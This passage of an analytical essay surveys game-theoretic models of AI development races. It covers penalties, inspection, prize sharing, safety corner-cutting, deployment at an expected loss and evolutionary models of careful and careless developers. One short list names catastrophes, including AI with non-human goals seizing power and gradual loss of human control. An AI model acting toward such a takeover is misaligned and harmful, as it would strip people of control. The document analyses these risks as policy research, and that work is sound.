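Any penalty of 1 or more removes the range of prizes in which both equilibria exist, so fear makes no difference to the remaining rows of the first table. A penalty of 1 therefore cuts races by twice as much when the states are fearful, from 60 to 40 per cent rather than from 50 to 40. Even the one-sided rule looks a little better, because when *V* is between 4 and 5, B knows the penalty will keep A out of a race, so B has nothing to fear and restrains. Total wins fall from 60 to 50, though A's share still drops from 30 to 10.

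Information can also calm this kind of fear. Baliga and Sjöström find that talk alone can bring the probability of a race close to zero if aggressive governments are rare enough. Inspection could do the same, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that verification does not change the payoffs. In this example, inspection could reduce races from 60 to 50 per cent but no further, because the remaining 50 per cent are prisoner's dilemmas, where assurance does not help.

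Raising the reward for restraint works differently from punishing racing. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings greater benefits and when each side expects it. Suppose shared benefits raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 4. Trusting states then race in 40 per cent of cases, the same as with a penalty of 1. Fearful states still race in 60 per cent, because a state that expects its rival to race doesn't expect to receive the higher reward.

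### If the winner does not pay, or the loser does not yield

A hegemon might refuse to pay its fine. If only losers pay, a state that races alone never pays, so mutual restraint holds only up to a prize of 5, whatever the fine. A state in a joint race has an even chance of losing and paying, so the race threshold becomes 4 + *e*. A fine of 3 cuts joint races from 50 to 30 per cent, but those 20 percentage points become uncontested wins. Total wins stay at 50 per cent for any fine, so a penalty has to take effect before the contest is over to make hegemony rarer.

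The other doubtful assumption is that a state facing defeat accepts a payoff of 0 and steps aside. Research on contests gives some reason to expect this once a rival has pulled ahead. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) describes a discouragement effect, in which early results reduce competitors' later effort. But A and B start level, and in the gap each would prefer the other to yield. With a penalty of 3 and a prize of 9, if neither state knows which of them will yield, each races with a probability of two thirds in equilibrium. Both then race in four cases out of nine, so the penalty makes these races less frequent but does not eliminate them.

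A state may also refuse because being dominated is worth less than 0 to it. Suppose it is worth −2 to the loser, whether or not the loser raced. The race threshold then falls by 2, which closes the gap at a penalty of 3. The 20 uncontested wins become 20 joint races, so the number of hegemons is unchanged, but the losers now resist.

A state can also resist by starting a conflict instead of racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may do this preventively because it fears what its rival would do with a decisive advantage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that facilitators of a role-playing exercise have often seen players who are behind start a conflict to prevent a rival's hegemony. The players were not governments, but their behaviour is a reason not to assume that an uncontested win would be peaceful.

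### What the example omits

The example so far leaves out accidents. Suppose instead that if either state races, each loses an expected 2 from disasters. Racing alone becomes less attractive, so mutual restraint is stable up to a prize of 7. But once B is racing, A bears the risk whatever it does, so the race threshold stays at 4. Trusting states would race in 30 per cent of cases and fearful ones in 60. A penalty of 2 reduces races further, to 20 per cent of cases for both trusting and fearful states, because a state can avoid the penalty by yielding but cannot avoid a shared disaster that way.

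This difference helps explain why published models disagree about whether danger deters racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way and finds that the shared cost cancels out of the decision. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the situation before a race begins and find that a large enough shared cost makes restraint stable. In their model too, neither country ever yields to a rival that is racing.

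The example also leaves out time, because each state chooses only once. In reality, a state could show restraint one year and race the next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a state that secretly resumed development would catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond.

If a race means that at least two states race, adding a third state with the same payoffs would leave the percentages in the first table unchanged, as long as all three face the same penalty or none. A state's incentive to race alone does not depend on how many others hold back, and a third state would join a race between the other two only for a larger prize. But if the penalty of 2 applies only to A, the third state would race against B whenever the prize is above 5, so joint races would make up 50 per cent of cases instead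 of 20. Under other assumptions, an extra competitor matters even when the rules are the same for all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI laboratories and finds that when their number rises from two to three, each raises the share of its computing power devoted to making its models more capable from 11 to 50 per cent. This is because each laboratory has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the danger as its own.

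Finally, the example treats detection as equally likely for both states. Suppose the fine is 6 and inspectors catch racing half the time, which gives the expected penalty of 3. If both states learn to hide their work and detection falls to a quarter, the expected penalty halves, races return to 30 per cent of cases and hegemonic wins rise from 20 to 35 per cent. If only B learns to hide, there are no joint races, because A still faces the full penalty. Hegemonic wins again come to 35 per cent, but all of them go to B, although the rule formally binds both states.

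## Why states and firms might race when nothing constrains them

A constraint can prevent only the races that would otherwise have happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning that might lead a state to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. It rests on four assumptions:

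- Developers could build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not can use it to take control of them.
- Every state's security therefore depends on who gets AGI first.
- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

A state that accepts all four still has to decide that racing is worth the danger. Supporters of racing give three reasons to think so. Safe AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may need more advanced systems to learn how to make AI safe, in which case slowing AI would also slow safety research. Once AI speeds up AI research, AGI and the dominance it brings could follow quickly.

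A constraint may weaken only one of these assumptions. For example, sharing the gains from AGI makes being first less important, and inspection can show that a rival is not racing.

### How much the winner gets

States and firms have little reason to race if losing does them little harm. Roussel and colleagues therefore make the winner's advantage adjustable, from a safe race in which the loser does as well as the winner to one in which the loser gets nothing.

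Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that first place alone would bring dominance, because a state would need a long lead. If AI capability were measured in levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are hard to keep, because catching up may be easier than pushing ahead and because AI companies cannot yet stop the most capable state hackers from stealing their models. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. If AI began improving itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its system, in which case no state would have the advantage.

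These are reasons to expect fewer hegemonic wins, but not necessarily fewer races, because governments act on what they believe the winner will get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. States could therefore race often even if none of them would achieve dominance.

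### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of corner-cutting in an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

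Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

*μ* sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. If *μ* is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any careful rival, but if *μ* is 10, skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

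Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If there are *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Lowering safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team also runs an extra risk of *ε* whenever it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Precautions fall as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rise as capability matters more.

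A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, because a weaker team has to take more risk to have a chance of winning. When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader lowers its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a narrow lead is dangerous. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster in a race where *μ* is 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

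| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when each knows both.

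More teams usually mean more danger. Gan cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

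In all three versions the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so the race makes a disaster more likely without changing the winner. But no team can stop cutting corners on its own, because it might then lose to a less careful rival.

Fewer disasters also mean that more races end with a winner. If the first safe AI makes its owner a hegemon, the most dangerous race in the table ends in a hegemonic win 33 per cent of the time, whereas a race with full precautions would always end in one.

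### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to allow for it. Two states again trade safety for performance, but now the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

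where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores and *m* is decisiveness. If the first state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when *m* is 5, and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

States are more tempted to cut corners when decisiveness is high, because each precaution they drop raises their chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states know only their own capability, or know neither side's, disaster becomes more likely as decisiveness rises, unless the risk is zero. For the case where both capabilities are public, they proved only that risk is higher when decisiveness is extremely high than when it is extremely low. In their simulations of that case, risk rose sharply, then dipped slightly once *m* passed 20.

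The theory's main illustration is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It increased spending enormously, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so the war, rather than greater decisiveness, may have changed its behaviour.

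Revealing capabilities can reduce or increase danger in this model. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, since the laggard has little hope and the leader has little to fear, but they cut their precautions drastically when they discover they are close. In a simulation with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

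The switch happens because states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to how decisive a small advantage is. They abandon safety to get that advantage if it settles the race, but quickly become careful again if luck matters more. States that don't know where their rival stands adjust more slowly in both directions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match this pattern to four Cold War cases:

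- **Hidden capabilities, large gap.** In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.
- **Public capabilities, large gap.** Most states that are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and do not try to build a bomb.
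- **Public capabilities, small gap.** The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later.
- **Hidden capabilities, small gap.** South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race.

The cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and the missile race fits it badly. If the United States was building missiles because it mistakenly believed it was behind, it should have slowed down after discovering the mistake in 1961. Instead, it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

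Danger also grows when the loser's tests, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. A state that takes precautions then bears all of the lost speed but gets only part of the benefit, because its safety also depends on how careful its rival is.

### Enforcement or assurance

In the corner-cutting models, competitors are already racing and choose how careful to be. Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, model whether they would race at all. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, representing the added danger of catastrophe.

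Two countries moving at the same pace each have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. By accelerating alone, a country therefore gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The table gives each country's payoff for two levels of danger.

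| Outcome for a country | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is 1 and a stag hunt when the cost is 3. In the stag hunt, each country would still accelerate if its rival did.

That last result assumes that one racer creates all the danger, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might create more. Suppose the danger from one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1, and the danger from two lowers it by 4. A country whose rival races then gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. This becomes a game of chicken, and one country can win without a contest, as in the two-state example.

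*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma in a different way. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and assumes that safety work reduces capability. Each country therefore cuts safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for a disaster because the paper argues that governments see defeat by a rival as immediate and loss of control as a later problem. The model therefore describes governments that ignore the risk of losing control, but cannot show that governments that take it seriously would also cut safety.

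In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that governments should take it very seriously if they accept the usual reasons for racing. Those reasons assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both points and draw three consequences:

- A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
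- A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its owner lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability needed for such an advantage would also make it harder to control.
- The few people in charge of the system would gain enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

If these dangers are large, even winning is worse than joint restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is a better than one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and still provide enough assurance. Katzke and Futerman also think a treaty might need little enforcement, because states would avoid violating it for fear of the resulting conflict.

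The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma are two cases of the same model, and the dispute is about whether *c* is larger than the gain from going first. Nobody has measured either quantity. A government that is confident it can control its AI and avoid an attack will estimate *c* to be low, and will race even if it is assured that its rival will not.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could recognize the danger and still race. Suppose it believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would mean either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the government considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, building is the safer choice. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would make holding back safer.

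This determines what a constraint has to do. When *c* is 3 in the RAND example, it only has to convince each country that the other is at least two-thirds likely to hold back. When *c* is 1, a penalty between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each country still needs assurance that the other will hold back. Only a penalty of more than 2 works without that assurance.

Countries that choose repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint without an outside enforcer. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and once either accelerates, both do so in every later round. Suppose *c* is 1, and each round without AGI gives each country 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 2 to a country that accelerates alone. If AGI is on average ten rounds away, accelerating first is worth about 11 and continued restraint 15. If it is only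 two rounds away, accelerating first is worth 7.25 and restraint 7. Restraint can therefore hold while AGI is distant but fail as it approaches, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan examines the moment when two states are each able to deploy AGI and have to decide whether to go first. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, each state loses *D*. The state that goes second receives a share *S* of the prize. The expected payoffs are

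leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, which is why the shared cost cancels out.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each state 100, and the follower gets nothing. The argument then has three steps:

1. Going first is better than going second once the prize is worth more than 12.5, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment.
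2. Going first has a positive expected value only once the prize is worth more than 37.5, because it also has to cover an expected disaster loss of 20.
3. If the prize is worth 20, going first yields −14 and going second yields −20. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, although it expects to lose by doing so.

Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster to 200 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 but raises the upper limit to 62.5. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss, rather than deterring deployment.

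Mistrust of a rival's competence makes this worse. If a state thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 per cent, going first also seems to reduce the risk of disaster. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium". Here it is worth 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. An accident that raised everyone's estimate of *D* would make the state even more eager to go first.

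This assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If both waited, neither would lose anything. With a prize of 20, a state should deploy first only if it thinks its rival is more than 70 per cent likely to deploy. Tan argues that voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but within the suicide region a believable promise to wait could be enough to make a pause hold. It would not be enough with a prize above 37.5, because a state would then want to deploy whatever its rival did.

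Other assumptions about timing reverse the effect of danger. Tan's states make a single decision at the end, but Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance as the race unfolds. In that model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

Sharing the prize eliminates the suicide region because it makes going second less bad. In the example, if the follower receives 40 per cent of the prize, both limits move to 62.5, the point where deployment also begins to benefit the two states combined. With an equal split, neither state ever has a reason to hurry. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a binding promise to share the profits of AGI.

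A promise to share the profits, like a fine, may not bind a winner with an irreversible lead. A share may also be poor compensation for a state that has lost its independence. Sharing would be more credible if it began before the race was over, for example through joint ownership of the project.

Tan's other remedy is to make each state pay a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan's formula sets the deposit at twice the cost of a disaster, or 200 in the example, which Tan admits is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. But in the formula, a state loses the deposit only if its AGI proves unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, it would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, so a deposit of 40 would have the same effect.

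Verification has different effects early and late in the race. If inspections show that a rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. But if inspections later show a laggard that its rival is about to finish, the laggard knows it is about to lose everything and may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize sharing, so that the laggard has less to lose by waiting.

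### Whether rivals will race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one state's decision to race can lead its rivals to race, because it makes them more afraid of losing and less hopeful that anyone will hold back. The expectation of a race can therefore produce one. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. The calls for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 have made that view harder to defend.

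Their case that the danger is not worth bearing depends less on the date. They list five possible catastrophes:

- AI that does not share human goals seizes power.
- People use an obedient AI to seize power.
- A rival starts a war to prevent a state from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions bring down the institutions that hold society together.
- People hand over control to AI gradually until they cannot take it back.

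If each of the five risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. The risks may not be independent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some may become more likely as others become less likely. They mainly argue that technical work on making AI obey its developers addresses only the first risk. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, and a race does not leave enough time to develop them.

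There are also two arguments against the claim that faster AI progress helps safety research. First, tests that reveal a dangerous system are useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race may be unable to. Second, if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. This second argument is weaker if AI systems do much of the safety research themselves, since a faster generation of AI might do the same work in half the time.

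Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their conclusion into a payoff table in three stages.

| Payoff to a state | Pro-racing view | After adding the dangers | After doubting dominance | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision, which adds the dangers, leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma because the table lowers the value of a joint race but not of racing alone, although a lone racer could also cause a catastrophe. Doubts about dominance remove the gain from racing against a state that holds back, but a state would still be willing to hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. Only the benefits of cooperation turn the game into a stag hunt, in which a state holds back if it thinks there is more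 than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

Those benefits include joint safety research, protection against misuse, and agreements that states can check and enforce. The final table is therefore based on the assumption that cooperation works well, which is one of the things supporters of racing deny.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Racing is the better choice in all four versions of the table, but they add that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance, which could make not racing the better choice.

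## Constraints that bind every developer

In many of these models, developers keep racing because each fears being the only one to slow down. A common constraint should ease that fear, because it slows their rivals too. But a rule that binds everyone can still be ineffective or even harmful if it changes the wrong part of what developers stand to gain.

### Careful and careless developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to work out when an AI race needs regulation. In their model, pairs of developers from a population of 100 race to complete the *W* rounds of work needed to dominate a field of AI.

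- A careful developer pays *c* per round for precautions and works at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and works at a higher speed, *s*.
- The two share a market worth *b* in each round. Whoever finishes first takes a prize, *B*, and they split it if they tie.
- A developer that is careless throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.
- In each round there is a probability *d* that someone exposes a careless developer, which then earns nothing from that round. This is the only regulation in the model.

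Han and colleagues calculate how common each of three strategies becomes among developers in the long run. Some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and some start out careful and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Developers copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs of the two unconditional strategies. One of its examples sets *c* at 1, *b* at 4, *s* at 1.5, *W* at 100, *B* at 10,000, *d* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.6. With these values, a developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

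| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Developer is careless** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

A careless developer with a careful rival finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the prize is worth 150 per round. It also earns an average of 1.2 per round from the market, for a total of 151.2. A 60 per cent chance of losing everything reduces the expected payoff to 60.5 per round.

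This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers earn 30.6 when all are careless and 51 when all are careful.

When the prize is large and close, two conditions decide what happens. Developers are better off if all are careful when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

and careful strategies spread through the population when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The second condition compares how the two strategies do against a rival that is equally likely to use either. If *s* is 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, which gives three zones:

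- **Innovation zone (*p* below 0.33).** Carelessness spreads, and developers are better off for it.
- **Dilemma zone (*p* between 0.33 and 0.78).** Carelessness spreads, although developers would be better off if all were careful.
- **Compliance zone (*p* above 0.78).** Setbacks are so likely that careful strategies spread without any regulation.

The example, with *p* at 0.6, is in the part of the dilemma zone where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once *p* passes 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 here, a developer no longer gains by being careless when its rival is careful, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Between 0.67 and 0.78, developers could stay careful if each had enough assurance that the other would too.

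The conditional strategy does not change these boundaries. A developer that starts out careful and then retaliates is behind after the first round, and in a short race for a large prize it never catches up.

### One fine in three zones

Suppose a regulator fines every careless developer an expected 20 per round, whether or not there is a setback. The table shows the effect in each zone.

| Chance of a setback | Payoff if all are careful | Payoff if all are careless | What spreads without the fine | What spreads with the fine |
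|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.2 | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | Carelessness | Care |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | Care | Care |

The fine changes behaviour only in the dilemma zone, where it raises payoffs from 30.6 to 51. Nobody in the compliance zone has to pay it, and developers in the innovation zone all pay it without becoming more careful. A fine of about 65 would make developers in the innovation zone careful too, but their payoff would fall from 61.2 to 51. Han and colleagues warn that regulation can suppress risks worth taking in this way.

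Their measure of welfare, however, counts only the developers. They find the same zones when setbacks hurt other participants in the race, but people outside the race have no payoff. With *p* at 0.2, developers gain 10.2 per round from being careless. If each setback also harmed outsiders by more than 51 per round, the amount a careful developer earns, the expected damage would exceed the developers' gain. The innovation zone is therefore a better fit for a technology whose failures ruin its maker than for one whose failures could kill bystanders.

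The fine of 20 is five times the whole market for a round. Smaller penalties fail because the prize is much larger than current revenue. A developer exposed during the race loses only that round's revenue, so even if exposure were certain (*d* = 1), a careless developer would get 60 against a careful rival and 30 against a careless one, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

Requiring the winner to get a licence before it can collect the prize would work better. In the same example, careful strategies would spread if inspectors caught careless winners about 43 per cent of the time and denied them the prize. But a hegemon could ignore the licence requirement, just as it could refuse to pay a fine.

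The model is much less informative about hegemonic wins. Two developers always tie if both are careful or both are careless, so only a mixed pair produces a sole winner. If nine developers in ten obey a rule, 18 per cent of random pairs are mixed, and the careless developer takes the whole prize unless it has a setback. If nobody obeys, every race is a tie, so partial compliance can reduce carelessness while producing more sole winners.

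### Distant prizes and voluntary pledges

Detection has more effect when the prize takes longer to win. Suppose dominance takes a million rounds instead of 100, so the prize is worth about 0.01 per round, and the chance of a setback is 0.1. With no detection, carelessness spreads and each developer earns 1.8 per round. If the chance of exposure is 0.6, a careful developer earns more than a careless one whatever the rival does. Detection then makes every developer careful but cuts their earnings by almost half, to 1.0 per round.

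Han and colleagues conclude that in some long races regulators should encourage risk-taking. Retaliation also works better in a long race, because one bad round does not decide the outcome. The conditional strategy resists carelessness over a wider range of risks than unconditional care does when detection is weak, but over a narrower range when detection is strong.

A regulator who doesn't know the risk cannot tell which zone the race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) propose a way around this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that break it face sanctions.

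The payoffs above show why this can work. Suppose a pledge takes effect only if both developers sign, and breaking it carries a penalty of more than 9.5 per round. When *p* is 0.6, both sign because signing gives each developer 51 instead of 30.6. Neither signs when *p* is 0.2, because signing would give them 51 instead of 61.2. The developers choose the outcome that is better for them, so the regulator needs to know only whether they kept the pledge.

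The scheme fails if developers underestimate the danger, or if most of the harm would fall on others. It also depends on sanctions for breaking the pledge. The White House accord is voluntary, like the pledge, but has no such sanctions.

### Unequal networks

In the original model, any developer can meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead place up to 1,024 developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. The results hardly change on a square grid where every developer has four or eight neighbours.

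The results change a great deal on scale-free networks, where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Carelessness becomes rarer across almost the whole range of risks and speeds, and rarer still when a developer's neighbours tend to be connected to each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that inequality in connections reduces the need for regulation, and that regulators could influence a whole population by intervening with a few well-connected developers.

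The likely reason is that a hub competes against the neighbours that copy it. In the dilemma example, a careless hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 30.6 from each contest, while a careful hub with careful imitators earns 51. The careful hub therefore stays successful, and its neighbours keep copying it.

But careful behaviour also spreads in cases where it counts as a loss in the model. At the frontier of AI, a handful of laboratories all compete with each other, so there may be no network of followers for a hub to lead. The result may apply better to the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models.

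### How the prize sets the pace

The evolutionary models let developers choose between two speeds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan instead lets each laboratory choose what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Gan's model covers the takeoff period, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the potential gains of all of them.

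Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger. A laboratory slows until one more month of delay would remove too little danger to be worth the wait. Gan calls the least it will accept the hurdle. For *N* racing laboratories the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is decisiveness and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories could gain. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all of them, the hurdle is just *r*.

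The hurdles differ for two reasons. Each racing laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, which turns *r* into *Nr*. It also hopes to take the prize from its rivals, which adds the second term. Under a common rule that moves all laboratories together, none gets ahead, so none can win the prize through speed.

Gan's main scenario has three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, and a prize worth half of what they could gain. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Under these assumptions, the racing hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

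| Three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Racing for a prize two-thirds smaller | 8.4 | 29 | 49 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| No reward for being early | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set decisiveness at the level that makes racing laboratories spend 50 per cent, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan's model assumes the speed of the race, and Gan uses it to examine what could explain that speed. Discounting and the shared danger together account for a hurdle of only 0.75 per cent, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest.

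It is harder to say how much of the catastrophe risk comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already counts all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger in effect gives every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

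Whether all three laboratories race or all slow down under the common rule, each has a one-in-three chance of being the winner when one of them takes the prize. But one of them takes it in 94 per cent of cases under the rule, compared with only 25 per cent when they race, because the other races end in catastrophe. The prize is commercial leadership, which is far short of hegemony. If it did bring hegemony, the rule that most reduced racing would also make hegemonic wins almost four times as common.

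### Audits and pledges without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House accord and concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speed as before. The audits could reduce danger by making laboratories devote more of their computing power to safety. If every laboratory raised that share from 5 to 25 per cent but kept racing, with all the rest going to capability, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

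Restraint by a single laboratory reduces the chance of catastrophe less than a common rule does. If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance then falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

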